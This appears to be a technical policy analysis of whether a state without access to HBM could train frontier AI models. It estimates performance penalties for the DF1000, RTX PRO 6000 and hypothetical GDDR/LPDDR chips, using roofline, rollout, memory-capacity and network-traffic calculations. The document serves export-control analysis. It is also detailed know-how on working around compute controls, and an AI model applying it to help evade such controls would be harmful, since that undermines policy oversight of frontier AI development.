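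The DF1000 probably has several dies. Nvidia's V100 of 2017, a large chip made on a 12 nm process, reached 125 TFLOP/s at 16 bits. Tom's Hardware's *China claims domestically-designed 14nm logic chips can rival 4nm Nvidia silicon* reported an earlier claim by Wei of 120 TFLOP/s for 14 nm logic bonded to 18 nm DRAM. Four dies at about that speed would come close to the DF1000's 520 TFLOP/s. This is a guess. If it is right, the DF1000's speed is less surprising, but the device costs more to produce than a single 14 nm chip.

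Wei has acknowledged the two main problems, according to TrendForce's *China's Dongfang Suanxin Unveils HBM-Free 14nm AI Chip* (2026): stacking often lowers yields, and limited access to advanced processes limits performance. Bonding whole wafers makes the yield problem worse because the factory can't remove bad dies before stacking. If 80% of the dies on each of three wafers worked, and the factory couldn't repair any, only 51% of the stacks would work.

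The rest of the product line has only been announced. ServerNews lists the planned DF2000 at 1,000 TFLOP/s and 15 terabytes per second, still at 14 nm, and the DF3000 at 2,000 TFLOP/s and 20 terabytes per second. TrendForce reports that the DF2000 will launch in the last quarter of 2026. But China Daily says the company will finish designing the next generation only by the end of the year, and a factory then needs months to make the first chips.

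Stacked DRAM won't necessarily disappear if the DF1000 fails, because other companies are working on it, mostly for running models. The US company d-Matrix (2025) announced a design for that purpose. Hsiao (2026), in *China-based Guangyu Xinchen says 3D-stacked edge AI chip has entered mass-production deployment*, reports on a Chinese chip for small devices outside data centres.

### What "HBM-free" means

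The DF1000 contains no HBM stacks from SK Hynix, Samsung or Micron. But its memory is stacked DRAM with very high bandwidth, so whether it counts as HBM-free depends partly on the definition.

The US limit on memory bandwidth per unit of area, control number 3A090.c, begins at 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre of stack or package, whether or not the memory follows the industry's HBM standard. An official notice, *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPE C71* (2024), records that the same rule created a licence exception for some HBM. The exception is for memory below 3.3 in the same units. HBM2, an old generation at about 3.1, is therefore controlled but may qualify for the exception. The Next Platform's *US Curbs HBM Exports To China* concludes that HBM2 could still go to China freely, but it treats 3.3 as the threshold of the control itself.

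The Next Platform assumes that an HBM die covers 100 to 125 square millimetres. Using that area, Micron's figure of 1.2 terabytes per second for HBM3E and Micron's 2.8 for HBM4, the main kinds of memory compare as follows:

| Memory | Bandwidth (GB/s) | Area (square mm) | Density (GB/s per square mm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LPDDR5X package | 68 | about 180 | 0.4 |
| GDDR7 package | 112 | about 170 | 0.7 |
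| HBM3E stack | 1,200 | 100 to 125 | 10 to 12 |
| HBM4 stack | 2,800 | 100 to 125 | 22 to 28 |
| DF1000 memory | 6,400 | 800 to 3,200 (assumed) | 2 to 8 |

GDDR would have to become about three times as dense to reach the threshold. The DF1000's memory is at or above it, unless it covers more area than four of the largest possible dies. By the physical measure the rule uses, this memory is closer to HBM than to GDDR.

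That has little effect on the DF1000. TrendForce cites a report that the DF1000's whole supply chain is domestic, and a Chinese factory selling DRAM to a Chinese chip company doesn't need an American export licence. The definition would matter to a foreign company that wanted to sell China DRAM wafers ready for bonding, and it would matter a great deal in an international agreement. Inspectors who count stacks at three companies would never see a DF1000. If the agreement covered all memory above a certain density, they would also have to watch ordinary DRAM factories and every plant capable of hybrid bonding.

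For the penalty ratios, the DF1000 counts as HBM-free because a state could build it after losing all access to HBM suppliers. But it needs its own category because, if the company's figures are right, it has no bandwidth penalty. It takes 1.9 DF1000s to match the peak performance of one H200 because of the DF1000's 14 nm processor.

### Estimating a chip that nobody has built

A state with several years and a large budget could design its own training chip around GDDR or LPDDR, with full-speed arithmetic and fast links, instead of choosing from this list. The chip's specifications would follow roughly from its die size, its process node and the length of the die's edge.

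**Arithmetic.** The processor in the H200 covers about 814 square millimetres and does 989.5 TFLOP/s, or 1.2 per square millimetre. An 800-square-millimetre die on the same 4 nm process would do about 970 TFLOP/s. GDDR interfaces take up more of the die than HBM interfaces for the same bandwidth, and subtracting 15% for this leaves about 830. The 15% is an assumption, and probably not one that is generous to the GDDR chip, because Nvidia's figures suggest that the loss can be small. Nvidia announced Rubin CPX, which uses GDDR, at 30,000 TFLOP/s for 4-bit numbers on one die, and the HBM version of Rubin at 50,000 on two, or 25,000 per die. Neither figure is clearly a dense rating.

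**Bandwidth.** A die of 25 by 32 millimetres has 114 millimetres of edge. Reserve 30% of that for links to other chips, and 80 millimetres remain. If the circuits for one memory package take 5 millimetres, 16 packages fit:

bandwidth = packages × bandwidth of each = 16 × 112 GB/s = about 1.8 TB/s for GDDR7

The RTX 5090 connects 16 memory packages to a die of about 750 square millimetres, so this many is feasible. The circuit board may be a tighter limit than the die. In a paper from the time of HBM2E, Micron estimated that an advanced board could carry at most about 384 data connections per processor, enough for 12 packages or 1.3 terabytes per second. Nvidia has since reached 512 connections, but a cautious estimate should cover the full range from 12 to 16 packages.

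By the same calculation, 16 LPDDR5X packages provide 1.1 terabytes per second of bandwidth. Each package needs twice as many connections as a GDDR7 package, but the connections are slower and easier to route.

**Capacity.** Sixteen LPDDR5X packages hold up to 512 gigabytes. GDDR7 reaches 96 gigabytes with packages on both sides of the board, as on the RTX PRO 6000.

**Process node.** For an older process, throughput can be estimated from the arithmetic per square millimetre of an older chip made on it. The A100 does 312 TFLOP/s on 826 square millimetres at 7 nm, and the V100 does 125 TFLOP/s on 815 square millimetres at 12 nm. Some of Nvidia's progress since then came from better design, which a state could copy without a better factory, so these figures somewhat underestimate what a new chip on the same process could do.

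| Chip | 16-bit peak (TFLOP/s) | Bandwidth (TB/s) | FLOP per byte of bandwidth | Chips to match one H200's peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | 989.5 | 4.8 | 206 | 1 |
| RTX 5090 | 209.5 | 1.8 | 116 | 4.7 |
| RTX PRO 6000 | 503.8 | 1.8 | 280 | 2.0 |
| Purpose-built, 4 nm, GDDR7 | 830 | 1.3 to 1.8 | 460 to 640 | 1.2 |
| Purpose-built, 4 nm, LPDDR5X | 830 | 1.1 | 750 | 1.2 |
| Purpose-built, 7 nm, GDDR7 | 260 | 1.3 to 1.8 | 140 to 200 | 3.8 |
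| Purpose-built, 12 nm, GDDR7 | 100 | 1.3 to 1.8 | 60 to 80 | 10 |

At 4 nm, replacing HBM reduces peak speed only slightly, but the processor has to do two to four times as much arithmetic as the H200 for every byte it reads from memory. Any large penalty for a purpose-built chip will come from waiting for data or from splitting the model into more pieces.

The 7 nm chip, by contrast, is so slow that GDDR7 gives it at least as much bandwidth per operation as HBM3E gives the H200. A state with only 7 nm factories would need nearly four chips for every H200, and HBM would hardly reduce that number unless GDDR's small capacity turned out to be a problem. Controls on HBM bandwidth therefore have the most effect on a state that can already make or buy advanced processors.

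## Estimate how far lower memory bandwidth slows the chips

The low bandwidth of a purpose-built 4 nm chip slows a run only in operations with low arithmetic intensity. Engineers identify these with the roofline model, which Patel and Singh use to compare chips:

attainable speed = the lesser of peak speed and (bandwidth × arithmetic intensity)

Dividing a chip's peak speed by its memory bandwidth gives its balance point, the intensity above which memory bandwidth no longer limits speed. The H200 has a balance point of 989.5 TFLOP/s ÷ 4.8 TB/s, or 206 FLOP per byte. An operation with an intensity of 100 FLOP per byte can reach at most 480 TFLOP/s, just under half the peak, while one with an intensity of 300 can run at full speed.

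### The big multiplications

Multiplying two grids of *n* by *n* numbers gives *n*² results, each the sum of *n* products, so it takes 2*n*³ FLOP. The chip reads two grids and writes one. At two bytes per number, that is 6*n*² bytes:

arithmetic intensity = 2*n*³ ÷ 6*n*² = *n* ÷ 3

For *n* = 4,096 the intensity is 1,365. In training, one grid holds weights and the other holds the activations of a micro-batch, the group of tokens a chip processes at once. For *m* tokens and a *k* by *n* grid of weights, the same count gives:

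arithmetic intensity = 1 ÷ (1/*m* + 1/*k* + 1/*n*)

The smallest of the three numbers matters most.

| Chip | Peak (TFLOP/s, 16-bit) | Bandwidth (TB/s) | Balance point (FLOP per byte) | Smallest square grid that keeps it busy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090 as sold | 209.5 | 1.8 | 116 | 350 |
| H200 | 989.5 | 4.8 | 206 | 620 |
| RTX PRO 6000 | 503.8 | 1.8 | 280 | 840 |
| H100 | 989.5 | 3.35 | 295 | 890 |
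| GB200 | 2,500 | 8 | 312 | 940 |
| LPDDR chip (invented) | 500 | 0.5 | 1,000 | 3,000 |

The LPDDR chip is a pessimistic case because it has about half the memory packages that would fit around a large die. Frontier models have grids several thousand numbers wide, so even this chip can run their main multiplications at full speed.

The RTX PRO 6000, which uses GDDR7, has more memory bandwidth relative to its computing speed than the H100 or the GB200. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on H100s at about 40% MFU, so a balance point near 300 is no obstacle to training a large model. The balance point of HBM chips has been rising for years. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* reports that computing speed doubled every 2.3 years and memory bandwidth only every 4.1, which doubles the balance point roughly every five years. Training software has had to use bandwidth more sparingly as a result,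 and a state without HBM would benefit from that work.

The *n* ÷ 3 formula assumes that each number travels from memory only once. No ordinary cache can hold whole grids this large, so the chip calculates the result one square tile at a time. For a tile *b* numbers wide, each 2*b*² FLOP needs 2*b* fresh inputs, or 4*b* bytes, so the intensity is *b* ÷ 2. The LPDDR chip needs tiles 2,000 numbers wide to reach its balance point. Such a tile takes up 16 megabytes if each running total is stored in four bytes, while the H200 needs only 0.7 megabytes. The H100's 50-megabyte cache could hold either tile, so a designer can compensate for slow memory here with a modest amount of SRAM.

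### Operations that wait on memory

*Performance Modeling and Workload Analysis of Distributed Large Language Model Training* (Kundu, Guo et al.) divides a language model's work into matrix multiplications, normalization and element-wise operations. Memory bandwidth generally limits the last two. Normalization, which rescales the activations, does only one or two FLOP per byte. Adding a layer's output to its input, an element-wise operation, does one FLOP for every six bytes. At these ratios speed depends on bandwidth alone, so the RTX PRO 6000 takes 2.7 times as long as the H200 on these operations, and the LPDDR chip takes 9.6 times as long.

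The optimizer's update is similar, moving about 30 bytes per weight for perhaps 15 FLOP in a common setup. But it happens only once per step, after the chip has processed all its micro-batches, and groups of chips that hold the same weights can divide the work.

Attention can fall above or below a chip's balance point, depending on how it is programmed. It compares tokens with one another, which produces a large matrix of scores for each of several dozen attention heads. If the chip writes these scores to memory and reads them back, it does about 64 FLOP per byte, well below every balance point in the table. FlashAttention, a widely used program, calculates the scores in tiles and never writes the full matrix to memory. For a text of 8,192 tokens, this raises the intensity to about 2,000 FLOP per byte. Engineers call this kernel fusion because it merges several operations into one program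 that keeps intermediate results on the chip.

Small experts make it harder to keep a chip busy because each one receives only a fraction of the tokens. Each mixture-of-experts layer in DeepSeek-V3 has 256 routed experts and sends each token to eight of them. If a chip processed 4,096 tokens by itself, each expert would receive 128 on average. With grids of 7,168 by 2,048, that gives an intensity of 118, too low even for the H200. An expert needs about 240 tokens to keep an H200 busy, 340 for an RTX PRO 6000 and 2,700 for the LPDDR chip. The usual remedy is to give each chip a few experts and send it tokens from many other chips. DeepSeek spread its experts across 64 GPUs, which would raise the average to about 8,000 tokens per expert, more than any of the three chips needs. But the tokens then have to cross the network, which is a weak point of most hardware without HBM.

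### One layer on three chips

An example layer is 8,192 numbers wide, about the width of Llama 3 70B, and has 12 square weight matrices totaling 805 million weights. It processes 8,192 tokens at once.

- **Weight multiplications** take 24*n*³ FLOP in the forward pass and twice that in the backward pass, for a total of 39.6 trillion.
- **Attention**, with fusion, adds another 3.3 trillion.
- **Normalization and element-wise operations** move 7.2 gigabytes if the engineers fuse none of them.
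- **The optimizer** moves 24 gigabytes. If it runs once every 16 micro-batches, each micro-batch accounts for 1.5.

Dividing the FLOP by peak speed and the gigabytes by bandwidth gives the times, in milliseconds:

| Operation | H200 | RTX PRO 6000 | LPDDR chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight multiplications | 40.0 | 78.6 | 79.2 |
| Attention | 3.3 | 6.5 | 6.6 |
| Normalization and element-wise | 1.5 | 4.0 | 14.5 |
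| Optimizer (one sixteenth) | 0.3 | 0.8 | 3.0 |
| Total | 45.2 | 90.0 | 103.3 |
| Total ÷ time for arithmetic alone | 1.04 | 1.06 | 1.20 |

The RTX PRO 6000 takes twice as long as the H200, almost entirely because its processor is half as fast. Its lower bandwidth adds about 1.5% to the time. The LPDDR chip has nearly a tenth of the H200's bandwidth and loses about 16%. By the same method, the purpose-built 4 nm chips from the previous section would lose between 6% and 11%.

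Engineers can reduce these losses further by merging each addition with the normalization that follows it, and other element-wise steps with the multiplications. This cuts the LPDDR chip's waiting from 20% of its arithmetic time to 11%. Running the full optimizer after every micro-batch could make the losses much worse, since each update would take an LPDDR chip 48 milliseconds.

Wider models lose proportionally less time to low bandwidth, because doubling the width quadruples the arithmetic per token but only doubles the activations. At a width and micro-batch of 2,048, waiting for memory would add 82% to the LPDDR chip's arithmetic time and 17% to the H200's. Tests on small models will therefore exaggerate the bandwidth penalty of a frontier run.

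No chip reaches its roofline in practice. The simplest way to account for this is to divide the baseline MFU by the bandwidth slowdown, which turns 40% on the H200 into 39% on the RTX PRO 6000 and 35% on the LPDDR chip. The LPDDR figure is probably too low, because much of the 60% lost on the H200 comes from the network and other delays, which slow memory doesn't necessarily lengthen.

### Shorter numbers

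Eight-bit arithmetic doubles a chip's balance point, from 206 to 412 on the H200. For the big multiplications, the inputs also take up half as many bytes, which nearly offsets the increase. With 16-bit results, the multiplications' intensity rises from *n* ÷ 3 to *n* ÷ 2.

The rest of the layer gains much less. Suppose that attention, normalization and the optimizer keep their original precision, and that the LPDDR chip gains as much speed from shorter numbers as Nvidia's chips do. The ratio of total time to arithmetic time then becomes:

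| Chip | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | 1.04 | 1.08 | – |
| GB200 | 1.06 | 1.12 | 1.21 |
| RTX PRO 6000 | 1.06 | 1.11 | 1.19 |
| LPDDR chip | 1.20 | 1.38 | 1.66 |

At 4 bits, waiting for memory adds two thirds to the LPDDR chip's arithmetic time. It also adds a fifth to the GB200's, so the LPDDR chip's penalty against this current HBM chip is 38%. The RTX PRO 6000 has no bandwidth penalty against the GB200 at any of these precisions.

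### Rollouts

Memory bandwidth limits rollouts much more, because the chips must read the weights again for each new token. *Memory bandwidth constraints imply economies of scale in AI inference* gives an extreme case in which a 1.6-terabyte model generates a single answer on 20 H100s. For each token, reading the weights takes 27 milliseconds and the arithmetic takes 0.05 milliseconds, so the chips run at about 0.2% of their peak speed.

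When a chip generates many answers at once, it can use each read of the weights for all of them. With *B* answers and 16-bit weights, the intensity is about *B*, so 206 answers would be enough to keep the H200's arithmetic units busy, and the LPDDR chip would need 1,000. But attention also needs the key-value cache, which stores intermediate results for every earlier token, and each answer has its own cache. Patel and Singh point out that memory therefore limits attention during generation at any batch size. By their figures, the cache for one answer from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model takes up 1.3 gigabytes at 4,000 tokens and 43 gigabytes at 128,000.

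If a group of eight chips runs this model to write 128 answers at once, each reaching 16,000 tokens, then at the halfway point the caches take up 344 gigabytes and the weights 140. The chips must read all 484 gigabytes to add one token to every answer.

| Eight chips of each kind | H200 | RTX PRO 6000 | LPDDR chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to add one token to every answer (milliseconds) | 12.6 | 33.6 | 121 |
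| Tokens per second, all answers | 10,200 | 3,800 | 1,060 |
| Time to finish the answers (minutes) | 3.4 | 9 | 32 |
| Slowdown against H200 | 1 | 2.7 | 9.6 |

The slowdown now equals the ratio of the bandwidths, and processor speed has no effect. More groups of chips would produce more answers per hour, but each answer would still take 32 minutes on the LPDDR chips. If each weight update has to wait for the last answer, the run takes longer. Developers can avoid some of this delay by training on answers from a slightly older version of the model.

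A smaller cache reduces the penalty. According to Patel and Singh, DeepSeek's models compress their caches roughly tenfold compared with the standard design. If the caches in this example were a tenth of the size, the same groups could write 1,024 answers at once. The H200s would then spend most of their time on arithmetic, and the slowdown would fall to 2.2 for the RTX PRO 6000 and 4.1 for the LPDDR chip. Storing the weights and caches at 8 bits instead of 16 speeds up every memory-limited chip by the same factor, so rollouts take up less of the run but the ratio of their speeds stays the same.

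Large batches slow each request, even with HBM. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) describes an industry test of Nvidia's newest system, Vera Rubin. Going from 5 simultaneous requests to 1,536 raised total output 61-fold, but each request ran at a fifth of the speed. With only one request, bandwidth may not be the limit. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* (2026) puts the bandwidth ceiling for a single answer on eight B200 GPUs at about 3,000 tokens per second, but real systems fall far short because of other delays. In that case, GDDR chips would probably slow down less than their lower bandwidth suggests.

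### What bandwidth leaves out

*Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, which compares how chips perform at generation and takes account of memory and the links between chips as well as FLOP per second. Nexithon Technologies reports that the index puts the GB300, an upgraded GB200, at about 25 times the capacity of an H100 on agentic work, the long tasks in which a model uses tools. The GB300 has only 2.5 times the H100's 8-bit speed.

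It also has only about 2.4 times the bandwidth, so the roofline can't explain a 25-fold gain either. Much of the difference must come from memory capacity, 288 gigabytes against 80, and from links that join 72 GPUs instead of 8. The index gives GPUs in the 72-chip rack about 1.9 times the capacity of similar GPUs in groups of eight. These are modelled estimates for agentic work only, but developers increasingly train models for that work. The figure of 2.7 for the RTX PRO 6000 is therefore probably too low for long rollouts on very large models, where a card with 96 gigabytes and slow links would have trouble holding enough caches.

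The HBM baseline is also improving faster here than in ordinary training. Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6-fold in one year, while 8-bit computing speed rose 2.6-fold (Li, 2026, *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*).

### Weighting training and rollouts

The two slowdowns combine as an average:

combined slowdown = (1 − *r*) × training slowdown + *r* × rollout slowdown

Here *r* is the share of chip time that the HBM baseline spends on rollouts. Learning from the finished answers counts as training, because the model processes all their tokens at once. A share measured in FLOP would understate *r*. In the 128-answer example, the H200s reach an MFU of at most 18% during rollouts. If the rest of the run reached 40%, rollouts that made up 10% of its FLOP would take about 20% of its time.

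Published evidence on *r* is thin. DeepSeek reported about 2.8 million GPU-hours for training V3 and another 147,000 for turning it into the reasoning model R1, so the second stage made up 5% of the total. For V3.2, released in late 2025, the company put post-training at more than 10% of the cost of pretraining. xAI's launch presentation for Grok 4 showed about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. The developers of OpenRLHF, an open-source program for reinforcement learning, say generation takes about 80% of the time. If that holds for all these models, *r* was about 4% for R1 and 40% for Grok 4. The Grok 4 figure is less certain because xAI didn't explain how it counted compute. The share for a frontier model in late 2026 could well be higher.

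The following table uses the 16-bit training times and the 128-answer rollouts to show how many chips would replace one H200:

| Chip | *r* = 0 | 5% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX PRO 6000 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 2.3 | 2.4 |
| Purpose-built, 4 nm, GDDR7 (1.8 TB/s) | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| Purpose-built, 7 nm, GDDR7 (1.8 TB/s) | 3.8 | 3.7 | 3.5 | 3.3 | 3.1 |
| LPDDR chip | 2.3 | 2.7 | 3.8 | 5.2 | 6.7 |

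Rollouts hardly change the result for the RTX PRO 6000, but at a 40% share they more than double it for the LPDDR chip. The compressed caches and larger batches would lower that LPDDR figure from 5.2 to 3.0. By contrast, a larger share of rollouts brings the 7 nm chip closer to the H200, because its slow processor is a handicap in training but not in rollouts, where it performs as well as any other chip with the same memory.

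A state with some HBM chips could reduce the average penalty by using them for rollouts and training on GDDR hardware. Nvidia planned a similar division for running models. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Unveils Rubin CPX Amidst Chart-Topping Blackwell Ultra MLPerf Results* describes how the GDDR-based Rubin CPX would read the prompts and the HBM-based Rubin would write the answers. For a run that would occupy 146,000 H200s and spend 40% of its time on rollouts, the state would need about 58,000 H200s and 175,000 RTX PRO 6000s. It would avoid nearly all of the bandwidth penalty with 60% fewer HBM chips, but it would have to send updated weights from the RTX PRO 6000s to the H200s throughout the run.

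## Estimate the extra splitting and traffic caused by small memory

The bandwidth estimates assumed that each chip already held its part of the model. How large that part can be depends on memory capacity.

### Counting the bytes

Adam, the usual optimizer, keeps two running averages for every weight. Standard mixed-precision training does most of its arithmetic in 16 bits and its updates in 32. Each parameter then takes up 16 bytes: 2 for the weight, 2 for its gradient, 4 for a more exact copy of the weight and 4 for each running average. Luo, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Training on Multiple Consumer GPUs with RoundPipe*, use the same figure. A model with 10 trillion parameters has 160 terabytes of model state, and one copy of it fills at least this many devices before any activations:

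| Device | 16 bytes per parameter | 12 bytes | 4 bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090, 32 GB | 5,000 | 3,750 | 1,250 |
| RTX PRO 6000, 96 GB | 1,667 | 1,250 | 417 |
| H200, 141 GB | 1,135 | 852 | 284 |
| Purpose-built LPDDR chip, 512 GB | 313 | 235 | 79 |

Storing Adam's two averages in 16 bits reduces the total to 12 bytes. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), an NVIDIA technical report, describes the effect on training as negligible. Yuan, Sun and Ye (2026), in *Horizon-LM*, also reach 12 bytes, but by omitting the exact copy of the weights.

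The 4-byte column depends on a method called ZeRO. Plain data parallelism would store all 16 bytes in every copy of the model. With ZeRO, each copy can keep its own weights and gradients while the copies divide the other 12 bytes among themselves. Each of *d* copies then stores 4 + 12/*d* bytes per parameter, which is barely more than 4 when there are hundreds of copies. Stage 3, the most thorough form of ZeRO, also divides the gradients and weights, so the chips must collect the weights from each other whenever they use them.

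Activations need memory in addition to the model state. For Llama 3.1 405B and a text of about 8,000 tokens, NVIDIA's Megatron Core report lists 5,575 gigabytes of activations and 7,290 of model state. Recomputing whole layers removes most of the activations but adds about a third to the arithmetic. Recomputing only the operations that take little compute adds less than 5%, and for DeepSeek-V3 it freed 42 of the 131 gigabytes of activations on each GPU.

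Small memory means each copy of the state must be split across more cards, which adds traffic and waiting, but it doesn't raise the minimum number of chips in a frontier run. The 5e26 target takes 146,000 H200s or, at the ratio of 2.0 found for ordinary training, 292,000 RTX PRO 6000s. The RTX PRO 6000s have 28 petabytes of memory in total, enough for 175 complete copies of the state.

### What the chips send each other

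The traffic depends on how engineers split the model. In the table, *P* is the number of parameters a chip stores, *W* the number it collects from other chips, *b* the number of tokens in a micro-batch and *h* the width of a layer. A pipeline stage has *q* chips, *t* chips share a layer in tensor parallelism, and *e* chips share a set of experts. Each chip contributes *c* tokens to those experts, and *k* of the experts process each token. Chips send all numbers in 16-bit format.

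| Kind of splitting | Bytes each chip sends | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 4*P* | once per step |
| Data, with weights divided (ZeRO stage 3) | 6*W* | every micro-batch |
| Pipeline | 4*bh* ÷ *q* | every micro-batch |
| Tensor | 16*bh*(*t* − 1) ÷ *t* | every layer of every micro-batch |
| Expert | 8*ckh*(*e* − 1) ÷ *e* | every layer of every micro-batch |

**Data parallelism** exchanges gradients in two steps. Each chip first sums one slice of the gradients from all the chips, then sends the result to the others. Each step moves about 2 bytes per parameter.

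**ZeRO stage 3** collects the weights twice, for the forward and backward passes, and then sends the gradients back. Fan, Narayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Tensor Parallelism*, put this at 1.5 times the volume of plain data parallelism, but it recurs with every micro-batch. A chip can hide the transfers only if it has enough arithmetic to do while the next weights arrive. For a dense layer with 16-bit weights, their formula reduces to a simple condition:

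tokens per chip in a micro-batch ≥ chip speed ÷ link bandwidth

An RTX PRO 6000 running at peak speed needs about 10,000 tokens with a 400-gigabit network adapter, which carries 50 gigabytes per second each way. An H200 collecting weights over NVLink needs 2,200 tokens. Luo, Gao and colleagues cite an earlier study in which a ZeRO system on consumer GPU servers spent about 70% of its training time on communication.

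**Pipeline parallelism** is far less demanding, because a stage sends only one set of activations forward and one set of gradients of the same size back. In an example from *An Efficient, Reliable and Observable Collective Communication Library* (2025), with four texts of 2,048 tokens and a width of 8,192, each transfer is 134 megabytes. This takes less than 3 milliseconds on a 400-gigabit adapter, while an RTX PRO 6000 needs 90 milliseconds to compute one layer of that size. Pipeline parallelism also reduces traffic between data centres. *JEEVES* (Deng, Song and colleagues, 2025) finds that splitting the pipeline of a GPT-3 run between data centres sends 75 gigabytes per step between them, compared with at least 175 for exchanging gradients.

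**Tensor parallelism** needs two exchanges per layer in the forward pass, and six in total if the chips recompute the layer during the backward pass, according to *RPEG* (2026). The table assumes no recomputation, which makes the total four.

**Expert parallelism** sends tokens to their experts and back, and the backward pass repeats both trips. With 4,096 tokens per chip, DeepSeek-V3's dimensions, and the experts spread over 64 chips, each chip sends 462 megabytes per trip. That should take 9.2 milliseconds at 50 gigabytes per second, which matches the measured time in NVIDIA's Megatron Core report for a layer of this size on H100 servers.

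Chips can do useful arithmetic during some of these transfers. *HOCCL* (Fei, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) therefore classes pipeline and data traffic as background traffic, whereas tensor and expert traffic usually holds up the next operation. On 32 H800 GPUs, background traffic still occupied about 10% of the computing units, which slowed the layers by about 8%.

### Why tensor parallelism rarely works over PCIe

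Dividing the time spent sending by the time spent on arithmetic shows why. For a standard layer with 12 square grids of weights, chips of speed *F* and links of one-way bandwidth *B*, the ratio is:

sending time ÷ arithmetic time = 2(*t* − 1)*F* ÷ 9*hB*

The layer in the bandwidth example was 8,192 numbers wide and processed 8,192 tokens. If eight RTX PRO 6000s share it, each card does 9.8 milliseconds of arithmetic at peak speed and sends 940 megabytes. The best one-way speed between two cards over PCIe 5.0 is about 56 gigabytes per second. At that speed, sending takes 16.8 milliseconds, or 1.7 times as long as the arithmetic. On eight H200s with NVLink, the arithmetic takes 5.0 milliseconds and sending takes 2.1.

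The ratio falls for wider layers and smaller groups. At a width of 28,672, sending would take the eight PCIe cards about half as long as calculating. With two cards sharing the 8,192-wide layer, sending would take about a quarter as long as calculating, which might be tolerable, but a group of two does little to solve a memory shortage. Luo, Gao and colleagues tested tensor parallelism on eight RTX 4090s, which use the older PCIe 4.0, and judged it too slow to be practical.

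### Pipeline idle time and the size of the batch

Without tensor parallelism, the obvious way to spread a large model over PCIe servers is a long pipeline, with the experts of each layer divided among the cards of one server. With *p* equal stages and *m* micro-batches, the pipeline bubble takes up this share of the time:

bubble = (*p* − 1) ÷ (*m* + *p* − 1)

With 16 stages and 64 micro-batches, each stage is idle 19% of the time. With only 16 micro-batches, the figure is 48%.

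More micro-batches shrink the bubble but enlarge the batch, which helps only up to a point. Averaging over more tokens makes the gradient less noisy, but once little noise is left, a larger batch doesn't let the optimizer take a proportionally larger step, and most of the extra arithmetic is wasted. DeepSeek-V3 used up to 63 million tokens per batch. The leading companies don't publish current figures, so the example below assumes 300 million, which is probably generous.

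Suppose the 10-trillion-parameter model uses 1 trillion parameters for each token. It has 100 layers, each 28,672 wide with 115 experts, and each token uses eight of them. The 5e26 target then covers 83 trillion tokens. The weights and gradients of one layer take up 400 gigabytes. A server with eight H200s can hold two layers. A server with eight RTX PRO 6000s can hold only one, because two layers need 800 gigabytes and it has 768. A single layer needs two servers of RTX 5090s. Micro-batches of 4,096 tokens are about the smallest that give each expert enough tokens to keep an RTX PRO 6000 busy.

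| | H200 | RTX PRO 6000 | RTX 5090 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips in the run | 146,000 | 292,000 | 690,000 |
| Pipeline stages | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| Chips per stage | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| Copies of the model | 365 | 365 | 430 |
| Micro-batches per copy | 200 | 200 | 170 |
| Bubble | 20% | 33% | 37% |

The RTX PRO 6000's bubble is larger because its processor is slower, so twice as many cards have to share the same batch. Its smaller memory doubles the length of the pipeline but doesn't enlarge the bubble. If the card had as much memory as an H200, the run would have 50 stages and 730 copies, each copy would get only 100 micro-batches, and the bubble would still be 33%.

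Memory does limit interleaving, the main remedy for the bubble. Each server takes *v* separate groups of layers instead of one, which changes *m* in the formula to *vm*. The H200 servers can hold two layers each, so they can interleave with *v* = 2 and cut their bubble to 11%. The RTX PRO 6000 servers can hold only one, so engineers would have to split each layer in half to do the same.

These bubbles are also minimums, because real stages are never equal. Fan and colleagues tested a four-stage pipeline whose ideal bubble was 4.5%, but the first stage spent 29% of each step on transfers and waiting, mostly because the last stage had more work. Better schedules recover some of the loss. *OptPipe* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reduced idle time by up to half within the same memory limit, partly by moving activations to the server's main memory.

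The batch limit eventually affects HBM clusters as well. When Fan and colleagues doubled a cluster from 6,144 to 12,288 GPUs without enlarging the batch, each GPU lost 8% of its speed. In the theoretical model from *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (2024), data movement seriously lowers utilization for three-month runs beyond about 1e28 FLOP, which is 10 to 20 times the targets used here. Larger batches would raise that limit, while slower chips or links would presumably lower it.

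### From traffic to a network

At the speed needed to finish in 100 days, a step of 300 million tokens takes 31 seconds. In that time each chip sends:

| Gigabytes per chip and step | H200 | RTX PRO 6000 | RTX 5090 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert traffic | 330 | 165 | 75 |
| Data traffic | 100 | 50 | 25 |
| Pipeline traffic | 12 | 12 | 5 |

A slower chip does less work per step and sends less data, so it needs a smaller share of a network adapter. One 400-gigabit adapter for every two RTX PRO 6000s would carry their data and pipeline traffic in 2.5 seconds, and the cards could compute during much of that time. The H200s, with one adapter each, would take 2.2 seconds. Both clusters therefore need about 146,000 adapters.

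In a common network design with three layers of switches, a switch with *k* ports serves *k* ÷ 5 adapters on average, and the network needs three cables per adapter. With 128-port switches, either cluster needs about 5,700 switches and 440,000 cables. About two thirds of the cables run between switches and would mostly be optical. The RTX 5090s, again with one adapter for every two cards, need 345,000 adapters, 13,500 switches and a million cables. Their network must also carry about half of the expert traffic, because each layer spans two servers.

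Every additional link is another possible bottleneck. In *TRANSIT*, Kim, Satchanov and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 64 H100s in 16 servers, then cut one server's connection from 400 to 100 gigabits per second. The whole job ran at half speed because the other servers had to wait for that one.

For the RTX PRO 6000, the expert traffic inside the server is the bigger problem. The 165 gigabytes take 2.9 seconds at 56 gigabytes per second, or 9% of the step. If the eight cards slowed each other to 27 gigabytes per second by all sending at once, they would wait 6 seconds, or 19% of the step. *Puro-2B* reports measuring that slower rate when averaging gradients. The H200s send twice as much data in 0.7 seconds.

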